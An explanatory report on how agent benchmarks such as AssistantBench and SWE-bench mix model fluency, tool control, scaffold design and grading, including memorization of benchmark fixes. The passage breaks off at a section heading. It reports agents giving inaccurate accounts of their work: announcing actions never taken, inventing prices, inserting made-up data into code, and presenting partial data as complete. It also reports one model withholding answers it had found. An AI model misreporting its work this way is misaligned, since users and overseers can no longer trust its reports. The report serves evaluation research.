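# Measuring orchestration and tool control separately from language fluency in agent benchmarks

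## What a single agent score mixes together

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools over many steps, for example to search the web, edit files, run commands or place orders. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported bug from a real Python project, then runs the project's tests on the repaired code. AssistantBench asks questions that a person would need some time on the web to answer. Such benchmarks usually report one score, the share of tasks the agent completed successfully. That score depends on at least four things: how well the model writes, how well it chooses and uses tools, what the surrounding software does, and how the marking code works. Two agents can therefore get the same score for very different reasons, though readers tend to treat it as a measure of the model.

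### One task from request to score

Suppose an office manager asks a language model to order ten more of the toner cartridges the office bought last time, as long as they still cost under 40 euros each. The model cannot do this alone. It takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing between calls. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out.

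That other software, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, loop and memory around the model. In the toner case, the scaffold offers an order history, a price lookup and an order form as tools. A good run goes like this.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the manager's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model outputs a structured call to the order history. The scaffold runs it and adds the result, called an observation, to the text that the model will see next: last time the office bought cartridge T-210.
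3. The model outputs a call to the price lookup for T-210. The observation is 38 euros.
4. As 38 is under 40, the model outputs a call to the order form for ten T-210s. The observation is an order number.
5. The model writes "I have ordered ten T-210 cartridges at 38 euros each" and calls no further tool, so the scaffold ends the loop.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the same cycle mathematically. At step *t*, the model draws a plan *Z* from a distribution *P*(*Z* | *M*, *O*), where *M* is the agent's memory and *O* is the latest observation. It then draws an action that depends on *Z* and *M*, and the environment's response feeds into the next step. Both *M* and *O* reach the model through the scaffold, so even a choice that looks like the model's own depends on what the scaffold gave it.

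The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the observations it received, which here is steps 2 to 5. The grader is the code or model that turns the finished run into a score. An outcome measure uses only the final answer or the final state, while a process measure uses the trajectory or the plan. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing a flight booking, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader for the toner task could check either the closing message or the shop's records, and the two checks would give different results for any agent that announces an order it never placed.

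Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", but Hugging Face's glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. Below, "scaffold" covers both.

A real run differs from the toner order mainly in scale. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research organisation runs 484 of the 500 problems in a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The prompt contains the bug report, the list of tools and the token budget (a token is a short piece of text that models read and write as a unit). The scaffold is a plain loop with a command line and file-editing tools, and it reminds the model after every turn how much budget remains. The model has no network access, and Epoch removes the project's later history so that the model can't copy the human fix. Unit tests grade the result. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled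 the scaffold, the environments and the token limits and re-ran key models, and their scores rose significantly. The rise did not come from better models, but it can't be attributed to any one of the changes because Epoch made them all together.

Graders can change a score just as much. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Here too, several changes were made at once, so the 53-point gain can't be neatly split between the grader and the scaffold.

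### Fluency, control and orchestration

Language fluency is the ability to produce well-formed, plausible text, including answers from memory, without consulting the environment. An agent that fails only in fluency finds the right toner cartridge, checks the price and places the order, but ends with a garbled copy of the order form's raw output. The toner still arrives, so a grader that checks the shop's records gives full marks, while one that reads the message may give none.

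Tool-grounded control means making the right tool calls and basing the next action and the final answer on what the tools return. Suppose the agent takes all the right steps in the right order, but the order form returns "out of stock", and the agent still writes "I have ordered ten T-210 cartridges at 38 euros each". The error is easy to miss because the sentence reads as well as the one in the successful run. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that once a model can act, its hallucinations can lead to concrete failures, not just incorrect text.

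Orchestration is deciding what to do next, which tool or sub-agent should do it, what information to give it, and when to stop. (A sub-agent is an agent that another agent calls to handle part of a job.) For example, the main agent might tell a purchasing sub-agent to "order ten T-210s" without mentioning the 40-euro limit, when the price has risen to 43 euros. The sub-agent makes a valid call, reads the result correctly and reports the price truthfully, and the main agent relays the report in clean prose. Each call was right for the instructions given, but the office overpaid because the main agent left out the limit. An agent also fails at orchestration if it keeps comparing suppliers until its budget runs out.

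Tool control and orchestration overlap, since choosing the next tool belongs to both. Roughly, tool control covers making a call and handling its result, while orchestration covers coordinating the calls and the workers. A team of twenty agents needs much more orchestration than a single agent with three tools.

Fluency can also be mistaken for control when the task is a question. A model asked what a T-210 costs might correctly say "about 38 euros" from memory. Researchers call answering from memory, without tools, closed-book answering. An outcome measure cannot distinguish it from a lookup. The score also depends on how willing the agent is to guess, so some benchmarks also report the answer rate, which is the share of tasks the agent answers, and precision, which is its average score on those tasks. If unanswered tasks count as zero, the overall score is the product of the two. An agent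 that answers 40 questions in 100 with a precision of 0.5 scores 20%, the same as one that answers 80 with a precision of 0.25, though most people would prefer to use the first.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

An agent's model contributes to both fluency and control, so these abilities don't correspond to separate parts of the agent. The parts are the model, which is a set of trained weights, and the scaffold, which is ordinary code. Much of the confusion about agent scores comes from assuming that the model supplies the fluency and the scaffold supplies the control.

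*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest list of what the model and the scaffold each contribute. The model understands language, reasons, plans and proposes actions. The scaffold controls what the model observes and what stays in its context, runs the loop (including retries, hand-offs and stopping rules), executes the actions, stores the state, and checks or repairs the results. For the toner agent, the two distinctions combine as follows.

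| | Language fluency | Control and orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | wording of the closing message; prices recalled from training | which tool to call and with what arguments; what follows from "38 euros"; when the job is done |
| Scaffold | message templates; repair of malformed output | which tools exist; how much of each result the model sees; retries, step limits, a check on the price before an order goes out |

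Much of the control is in the top row, so holding one component fixed does not isolate an ability. SWE-bench has a full leaderboard, open to any kind of system, and a "bash only" track in which every model uses only a command line, in the same minimal loop. Score differences on the bash-only track come from the models, but the scores don't show whether one model is ahead because it recalls more about popular Python libraries or because it reads error messages and acts on them.

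*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most agent benchmarks for conflating the model with the scaffold, and recommends varying each independently. That would settle only the question of how much each component contributes to the score. Even then, the contributions may not reduce to two fixed percentages, because Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that a scaffold that helps one model a great deal may do little for another, or make it perform worse.

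### Ways of telling them apart

Researchers have tried several interventions, and each removes or exposes a different part of the mixture.

- They can remove the tools and run the model closed-book. If the score hardly drops, the benchmark rewards memory. It does not follow that the agent relied on memory when it did have tools.
- They can swap the scaffold and keep the model. This shows what the scaffold contributes for that model, on those tasks.
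- They can inspect the trajectory, for example to see whether a price lookup came before the order and whether the closing message matches what the order form returned. Yehudai and colleagues describe the difficulties. Comparison with a reference path penalises valid alternatives, a language model acting as judge is more flexible but less reliable, and marking each step separately ignores how steps depend on one another.
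- They can score the decision. The researcher describes a situation, such as a request for toner that names no model, and checks whether the agent asks or guesses. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives a check of exactly this kind for coding agents, and another on whether the agent runs the validator before it declares a changed build file complete.
- They can simulate the execution, which means taking an agent's plan for dividing up the work and calculating how it would fare, with no real workers running. *OrchBench* (2026) scores orchestration plans in this way.

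Items further down the list focus less on whole tasks and more on control by itself. They are also less realistic, because an agent that picks the right move in a described situation may still choose wrongly forty steps into a real job.

### Three positions on what to measure

Some researchers argue that control needs its own measures. If an agent orders toner without checking the price in a month when it happens to be 38 euros, an outcome measure gives it full marks, but the agent overspends the next month. On this view, the first month's score was already misleading. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) accordingly calls final task success an insufficient unit of measurement for agents meant for deployment. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on orchestration and argues that existing benchmarks consist largely of single-agent or general-purpose tasks, which makes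 it hard to evaluate systematically how well a model directs a group of agents. The models tested differed in the quality of the orchestration process as well as in accuracy, efficiency and cost.

Others answer that the deployed system's result is what counts, because nobody uses a model without a scaffold. Anthropic likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and scaffold together. Its engineers found that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order was too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers had not thought of. For example, if the order form displays the price, an agent can sensibly skip the lookup, and a process measure that requires the lookup marks a good run as a failure. Anthropic therefore advises that it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". But it also tells developers to read trajectories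 before they trust a score, and the example graders in the same guide include required tool calls.

A third group expects the question to change because models are absorbing orchestration. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this using a policy, π, the rule that maps a situation to an action. In older "pipeline-based" agents, hand-written logic works on the model's output, so the action is *f*(π_model). In the "model-native" agents it sees emerging, training has moved planning, tool use and memory into the weights, so π_agent is simply π_model. Hugging Face's glossary is more cautious and says an agent's behaviour depends partly on the weights and partly on the software around them. The essayist Dan McAteer thinks multi-agent orchestration and tool selection may be among the next functions to move into the model. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026),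 he writes that the functions that serve the human, such as permissions and trust, remain outside it.

Developers report experiences that fit this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that periodically cleared Claude Sonnet 4.5's context because the model wrapped up its work too early as it approached its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer useful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes letting Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tool results, which the scaffold had previously fed back in full. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic writes that "the orchestration decision moves from the harness to the model". But engineers changed the scaffold to allow this, so a comparison of the two scores by component would attribute the gain to the scaffold.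 Anthropic also still builds elaborate scaffolds for coding sessions that last several hours, with separate planner, generator and evaluator agents, and it reports that scaffold design still has a substantial effect on such work.

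## AssistantBench: models without tools outscored web agents

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 questions that take a person at least several minutes of web browsing to answer. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, scored twice as high without tools as it did inside the paper's own browsing agent. The benchmark is therefore useful for seeing how much of an agent's score can come from language fluency. But the result is easy to overinterpret, because most of the gap comes from how often each system answered, and much less from how good its answers were.

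### Collecting the tasks

To collect questions that people really had, the researchers first asked 20 of their contacts and co-authors what they had recently needed to look up, and received 128 tasks. They dropped 56, including a request for the cheapest *Lion King* ticket for that night, whose answer would soon be out of date. Two crowdworkers used the remaining 72 as templates for 102 more, for example by swapping the actor in a question about films on Netflix. Another 35 professionals, in fields such as biology and law, contributed 40 tasks based on searches from their own work.

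In one task, an agent must identify which gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York have fitness classes before 7am. It has to find the gyms on a map, open each gym's website, read the timetable, discard the gyms that open too late, and stop once it has checked them all. The benchmark's answers are spread across 525 pages on 258 websites. About 70% of the professionals' tasks have the answer on a single page, compared with 20% of the others.

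The answers also had to stay the same long enough to be useful. About 43% of the tasks include a date that permanently fixes the answer, and another 15% ask about things that rarely change. The researchers expected the answers to the remaining 41%, such as the gym timetables, to hold for a year but perhaps not much longer, so an agent that finds the correct timetable in 2026 may score zero.

The test set contains 181 of the tasks, and its answers are not public. The other 33 tasks form a public development set, which contains none of the professionals' tasks. It matters which of the two sets a later score comes from.

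### Scoring a partly right answer

A program grades the answers and gives partial credit. It scores a text answer by comparing its words with those in the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Potash Markets - Clark Street" and the agent answers "Potash Markets", all of the agent's words are right, but it gave only half of the reference's words. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of those two shares, which is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

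For a number, the score depends on the ratio between the true value *A* and the prediction *A′*:

score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(max(*A*, *A′*) / min(*A*, *A′*)))

A guess of 200 when the truth is 100 gives a ratio of 2. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so the guess earns 0.70, and a guess of 50 earns the same. The score reaches zero when the guess is ten times too large or too small. (Yoran and colleagues print the logarithm without a base, but they place the zero at one order of magnitude, which implies base 10.)

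Some questions require a dictionary, an answer in which each value has a label. One asks for the cheapest carrier for posting a DVD from Connecticut to Colombia, and its price. The reference answer is USPS at 41.75 dollars. The grader compares values that have the same label, using the word rule for text and the ratio rule for numbers, and gives zero where a label is missing. It averages these scores once over the reference's entries and once over the agent's, then takes the F1 of the two averages. An answer of FedEx at 50 dollars would score 0 for the carrier and 0.92 for the price, but still earn 0.46 overall.

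Partial credit makes sense for an agent that did the work and got a detail wrong, but a decent guess can earn the same credit. One task asks for the lowest price of a single-family house sold in January 2023 in Queen Anne, a Seattle neighbourhood. The reference answer is $1,010,000. A model that knows only that houses there are expensive, and guesses $1.5 million, scores 0.83 without looking up any sales.

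Yoran and colleagues therefore also report exact match, which gives 1 for exactly the reference answer and 0 for anything else. The two measures can differ greatly. In a side experiment, they took questions from FanOutQA, a benchmark whose answers are all on Wikipedia, and removed those that closed-book GPT-4-Turbo answered well. The closed-book model got none of the remaining 31 exactly right, because the filter had removed any that it did. On the other measure it still scored 40.9%, higher than every system that had tools.

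### The results with GPT-4-Turbo

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo in every system, so the differences come from the scaffolds. Two systems had no tools. The zero-shot version received only instructions, and the one-shot version also received a worked example that split a question about the Beckhams' Instagram followers into smaller questions and answered each from memory. Two other systems could search Google.

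The web agents worked in a real browser. At each step of SeeAct, an existing agent, the model first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, then matches that description to an element of the page, such as a button. Yoran and colleagues built SPA (See-Plan-Act) on top of SeeAct. SPA adds a plan that the model can revise at each step, a memory buffer for facts it will need later, and actions for moving around the open web, such as running a search or going back a page. Both agents had to stop after 30 steps.

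These are the results on the 181 test tasks, in per cent.

| System | Accuracy | Answer rate | Precision | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, zero-shot | 16.5 | 53.6 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| Closed-book, one-shot | 22.2 | 89.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |
| Search, zero-shot | 11.8 | 60.2 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Search, one-shot | 10.7 | 48.1 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| SeeAct | 4.1 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 2.2 |
| SPA | 11.1 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
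| SPA, then closed-book one-shot | 25.2 | 91.7 | 27.5 | 9.9 |

Accuracy is answer rate times precision: 0.895 × 24.8 = 22.2 for the one-shot closed-book model, and 0.359 × 30.9 = 11.1 for SPA. SPA's answers scored higher on average, but it gave only 65, while the closed-book model gave 162. SPA's lead over SeeAct also comes mostly from answering more often. Because SPA's planning, memory and extra actions were added together, we can't tell how much of that lead came from better orchestration and how much from having a search action.

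The last row is an ensemble that uses the one-shot closed-book answer wherever SPA returned nothing. SPA's own answers contributed 11.1 points, as before. The other 14.1 of the 25.2 points, more than half of the best score, came from answers the model wrote without opening a web page.

### Whether browsing made the answers better

There is little evidence that the closed-book model scored well by guessing while the agents were careful and reliable. The zero-shot closed-book prompt had a precision of 30.7, level with SPA. On exact match, which gives no credit for rough guesses, the one-shot closed-book model got about 15 tasks right, compared with 10 for SPA and 4 for SeeAct. SPA did better as a share of answers given, with 10 exact answers out of 65 compared with about 15 out of 162, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

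Comparing precision is also problematic because each system answered a different set of questions, and SPA may have answered the easier ones. The ensemble's score makes it possible to compare SPA with the one-shot closed-book model on the same tasks. Assuming the ensemble's fallback reused the same closed-book answers, 14.1 of the closed-book model's 22.2 points came from tasks that SPA left blank, and the other 8.1 came from the 65 tasks that SPA answered. On those 65 tasks, the closed-book model averaged about 23 per task and SPA averaged 31. Browsing therefore probably improved the answers by around 8 points on the tasks where it produced one, though with 65 tasks and a single run, the difference could partly be luck.

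The search systems averaged 19.5 and 22.4 on the tasks they answered. By the same calculation, the closed-book model would have averaged about 25 and 28 on those tasks. Reading search results seems to have made GPT-4-Turbo's answers worse.

The agents look better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. SPA had higher precision than the one-shot closed-book model (37.7 against 28.8) and a higher exact-match score (8.8 against 6.6). Its accuracy was still far lower (12.9 against 21.9) because it answered 34% of the tasks, while the closed-book model answered 76%.

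SPA also earned its points on different tasks. Yoran and colleagues call a task hard if neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet could earn half marks on it closed-book, and 116 of the 181 tasks are hard. With GPT-4-Turbo, SPA scored 9.1 on these and the one-shot closed-book model scored 4.2. This comparison favors SPA because the definition guarantees a low closed-book score. But over half of SPA's points came from hard tasks, so its successes did not come only from the model's memory.

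The effect of answering more often is much clearer. The best evidence is in Inspect Evals' *AssistantBench*, a set of results from March 2025. Inspect Evals is an open collection of AI tests, and its maintainers reran the zero-shot closed-book test, in which the model has no tools, on the 33 public tasks. They used the same version of GPT-4-Turbo but worded the prompt differently. In the original run, the model answered 42% of those tasks and its accuracy was 18.1. With the new prompt, it answered 85% and its accuracy rose by almost half, to 26.5, while its precision fell from about 43 to 31.

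Prompt wording may also have affected the original comparison. Yoran and colleagues told the closed-book model to leave the answer blank if it didn't find one, but told the search systems to leave it blank if they were unsure.

Still, the answer rate can't explain everything. Inspect Evals also tested GPT-4o, a later model, both closed-book and with a browser and a search tool. With the tools, it answered more of the tasks (94% against 88%) but scored lower (20.1 against 30.1). The browser result is from a single run on 33 tasks, so it needs some caution, but the agent's lower score clearly came from worse answers rather than from abstaining.

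### How the systems failed

Yoran and colleagues went through the errors on the development set by hand. SPA made 30 errors on the 33 tasks. Six were wrong answers, and in the other 24 it gave no answer. Eleven of those 24 were navigation failures, in which the agent took a path that would not lead to the answer or scrolled up and down the same page in a loop. Another 7 were grounding failures, in which the agent failed to operate the page, for instance by missing a click or not recognising an element. Five runs crashed for technical reasons, and in the remaining case the agent saw the right answer but didn't return it.

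SeeAct failed all 33 tasks, 21 because of navigation errors and one because of a wrong answer. SPA, which adds planning and memory, made fewer navigation errors and gave more wrong answers, as one would expect from an agent that finishes more often. In this report's terms, navigation errors are mostly failures of orchestration and grounding errors failures of tool control. Very few of these errors involved language fluency.

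The closed-book model failed in the opposite way. About 85% of its wrong answers contained invented facts, and the rest were out of date. One task was to calculate how much a family visiting the Seattle Children's Museum four times in a year would save with annual passes. The model set out a sensible method but made up the prices, $12 for a ticket and $135 for a family pass. The answer reads as though somebody had checked the museum's website. When the model declined to answer, it usually gave a reasonable plan for finding the information, but it had no way to carry out the plan.

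For the search systems, 80% of errors began with a search that didn't return the needed information. In half of those cases the results were irrelevant, and in more than a third the task needed an interactive tool, such as a map for measuring distances. The researchers also tested ChatGPT with web search and code execution, and it got more than 90% of the development tasks wrong. Its most common error was relying too heavily on the search results. In about 15% of cases it put made-up data in its code, then presented the output to the user.

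### What the logs of newer agents contained

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran twelve newer models on the 33 public tasks as part of a larger comparison of agents. All twelve used Browser-Use, an open-source scaffold that lets a model control a web browser. The researchers used a language model to flag particular behaviours in the logs, then checked samples of the flags by hand.

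Some agents got higher accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find ten years of snowfall data, but it found only some of the years and presented them as the full estimate. When a review site blocked o4-mini, it returned a figure from what it called external knowledge. A comparison between closed-book models and agents would not reveal this behavior, because both agents used their tools and then filled the gaps from memory.

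One of the flags marks final answers that the agent had not fully backed up with retrieved evidence, such as when it found the nearest bar and said it was wheelchair accessible without checking. Among runs that gave an answer, the flag applied to 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones (those scoring at least 0.75). Human checkers agreed with 87% of the flags in a sample of 49 flagged runs. After discounting for that, roughly four in ten successful answers rested partly on something the agent hadn't looked up. This is probably the strongest evidence from AssistantBench that an agent can get a good outcome despite poor control, because these agents had working tools and the grader accepted their answers.

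In eight cases, an agent came across the reference answer, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper online. In the examples that Kapoor and colleagues show, the agents didn't simply copy it. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent found that the answer to a question about late-night food was McDonald's, then searched for the restaurant's opening hours. A GPT-4.1 agent found the name of the right paintball park but couldn't confirm its distance from a karting track, so it submitted a blank answer. Eight cases in nearly 400 runs can't have changed the overall results much, though each task counts for 3 percentage points in the score of a model tested on only 33 tasks.

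AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess, and some models followed this instruction so strictly that their scores fell. Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 7.3%, sometimes withheld an answer after finding the information it needed, because of uncertainty about whether that information was sufficient. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such an instruction belongs in the scaffold, not the task. The score depends partly on how literally a model interprets the instruction. A user might prefer a model that withholds uncertain answers, so it is debatable whether this was a mistake, but accuracy gives no credit for it.

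The benchmark and the scaffold also gave conflicting instructions about how to abstain. AssistantBench's instructions call for a blank answer, while Browser-Use's call for some text and a marker that the task was unsuccessful. On a question about the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island, Claude Opus 4 followed the scaffold and explained at length why it could not find a reliable answer. The grader treated the explanation as an attempt. Kapoor and colleagues report that such cases reduced both accuracy and precision. Precision fell because refusals that should have counted as blanks were graded as wrong answers.

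Many failures may have had little to do with the model's decisions. The log analysis flagged 56% of the runs that scored zero as ending without a final answer in a way that suggested a browser or scaffold crash. A model tested with a more reliable browser tool might have scored quite differently.

### The newest scores

The leaderboard has hardly changed since 2025 because the team has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability, according to Princeton University's *HAL* front page. Princeton's *AssistantBench* page lists 15 models, all using the Browser-Use scaffold on the 33 public tasks. OpenAI's o3 is first at 38.8% and GPT-5 second at 35.2%. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, scored 11.8% with high reasoning effort and 7.1% without it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat larger dataset from the project,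 with 18 models and a second scaffold but the same 33 tasks.

Even the order of the top two depends on the measure. Peter Kirgis, a co-author of the leaderboard paper, noted in a post shown on Princeton University's site that GPT-5 had higher precision than o3 and guessed less.

GPT-4o scored about 30% on the same tasks with no tools in the Inspect Evals runs, and 13 of the 15 models on the leaderboard scored less than that with a browser. This comparison is rough because the prompts differ and most of the leaderboard models are newer than GPT-4o. But it suggests that the 2024 result, where models without tools outscored web agents, was not limited to GPT-4-Turbo or to SeeAct and SPA.

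The most recent result on the full 181-task test set comes from *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), which describes an agent called SDP. SDP turns each condition in a question into a separate check and doesn't use a finding in later steps until there is evidence for it. This design responds directly to the kind of half-supported answer that Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs. SDP uses a search service and reads the text of web pages without a browser, so it can't fill in forms or operate a map. Wizwand's benchmark tracker, *SOTA Web Reasoning benchmarks and papers with code*, lists SDP's accuracy as 31.8%, which is 6.6 points above the best GPT-4-Turbo ensemble of 2024 on the same test set. SDP can't be ranked against o3 because o3's 38.8% comes from the smaller public set.

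Nobody appears to have published a closed-book run on AssistantBench with a 2026 model, so its comparison of models without tools and web agents is out of date. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of recent models with and without search on four other benchmarks, including BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 on BrowseComp from memory and gained 49.4 points from search. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score of the models tested, but gained only 28.5 points. Tools now help a great deal, at least on BrowseComp, so it would be wrong to assume that the 2024 finding that they lower the score still holds.

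A new closed-book run on AssistantBench would have to use the hidden test set. Yoran and colleagues printed 20 development questions with their answers in their paper's appendix, and the whole development set of 33 tasks is online. A current model could score well on that set by recalling answers from its training data.

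## SWE-bench: what passing the tests shows and what it leaves out

SWE-bench's grader runs the repaired code and ignores everything else the agent wrote, so a plausible guess earns no points for its plausibility, as it could on AssistantBench. SWE-bench therefore looks like a much purer test of control, although a model can also pass by remembering a fix instead of working it out. The tasks come from public projects whose developers fixed the bugs years ago, and a model may have read those fixes during training.

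### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench draws its tasks from pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, it includes only pull requests that the maintainers merged and that also changed the project's tests. Each task pairs one such change with the issue (bug report) it resolved. One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites.

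1. The agent receives the issue, which reports that Django accepts usernames with a line break at the end.
2. It also receives a snapshot of the repository, meaning Django's code as it stood before the fix.
3. The agent edits the code, and its edits form the patch. The human developer's fix, called the gold patch, replaced `$` with `\Z` in two patterns. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end.
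4. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs the tests that failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. Here, such a test would try a name with a trailing line break and expect Django to refuse it.
5. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix. These catch a patch that breaks something else, for example by refusing ordinary names too.

The agent sees neither set of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older feature scores the same as no patch.

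The original 2023 benchmark has 2,294 tasks. Some had vague issue descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding agents. Its range is narrow. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) notes that 46% of its tasks come from Django, and Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in well-known projects. SWE-Bench Pro, a separate and later benchmark, has longer tasks from public and private repositories, including 731 in its public part.

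### What the score leaves out

An agent scores zero if it explains the line-break bug clearly but leaves `$` in the code, and gets full marks if it makes the change without writing any explanation. The tests therefore detect when an agent claims a fix it never made, which is the coding equivalent of announcing an order it never placed.

The score doesn't show how the agent found the fault or whether it checked its own work. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes many scaffold designs, including some, such as SWE-agent and CodeR, in which the model writes its own test to reproduce the bug. An agent that submits its first edit unchecked gets the same mark as one that checks its work, if both patches pass the tests. An engineer who found the issue ambiguous would ask its author, but an agent in the standard set-up has nobody to ask (a later section returns to this).

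Shibaev and colleagues tested what kind of ability the score reflects. They took seven public models that developers had trained further on recorded runs of agents fixing issues, and gave them three other jobs in Django's code: writing a method from its description, finishing a half-written method, and repairing a corrupted one. The extra training improved performance on these jobs little or not at all. They conclude that it taught a narrow skill, but the three jobs involved no tools, so the result is also consistent with the training having mainly improved tool use. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

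### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

An agent normally has to search the repository for the code it needs to change. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the issue and the project's name, but not the repository, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks.

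A model that knows Django well might work out the right file from the issue without having memorised the task. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. The table shows the results for two models, in per cent, and its last row comes from another test, described below.

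| | Verified | Other SWE-bench tasks | Newer issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, correct file | 76 | 69 | 59 | 55 |
| o3, correct file, issues that mention no path | 70 | 63 | 50 | 47 |
| Claude 4 Opus, correct file | 73 | 71 | 56 | 56 |
| Claude 4 Opus, overlap with the real code | 34.9 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 13.9 |

(These figures come from the paper's charts. Its abstract gives a slightly lower maximum, 53%, for the other popular projects.)

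Memory of the benchmark doesn't explain all of the 76%, since o3 scored 55% on projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. The 17-point drop from Verified to newer issues from the same projects is better evidence of memorization, because general familiarity with the projects should help with both. Some of the drop could still come from the newer issues being harder, or from files that have moved since the model was trained.

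Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and 159 from SWE-rebench, which continually adds new tasks. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named every file in the real fix for 65% of Verified tasks and 12% of BeetleBox tasks.

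That gap exaggerates the role of memory. Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 73% of Verified tasks and 43% of BeetleBox tasks, so the files it missed in BeetleBox, where fixes probably span more files, were usually the remaining ones. A 30-point gap is still large, but it shrinks when the model also has a list of the repository's files, which any real agent can get with one command. With the list, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 84% of Verified tasks, 69% of BeetleBox tasks and 87% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. Memory seems to help most when the model lacks information that a working agent would have.

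### Reproducing the fix

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could write the fixed code from memory, since a model can know where a bug is without knowing the fix. They deleted the affected functions from a file and gave the model the rest of the file, the issue and the functions' names. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's answer also appeared in the real, fixed function. For Claude 4 Opus the share was 34.9% on Verified and about half that on newer issues from the same projects. o3-mini reached only 3.6% on Verified.

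This overlap shows familiarity with the code more than with the fix, because a repaired function usually keeps most of its old lines. Liang and colleagues also compared the answers with the buggy version. Claude's answers were closer to the fixed version than to the buggy one by only a few percentage points, and OpenAI's generally by less than two.

In another test, the models saw only the code leading up to each changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be coincidence, because a changed passage can be a single obvious line. The researchers report no comparison with newer tasks.

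OpenAI found more striking examples with newer models. It had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit anything they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the gold patch, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue's details and the gold patch, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change in another project and quoted the comment above it. The models are unlikely to have inferred these details.

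OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a different group of models. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and noted when a model supplied task details that weren't in the prompt. Every model did so for more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled concrete parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it may have inferred.

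### How much memory helps a working agent

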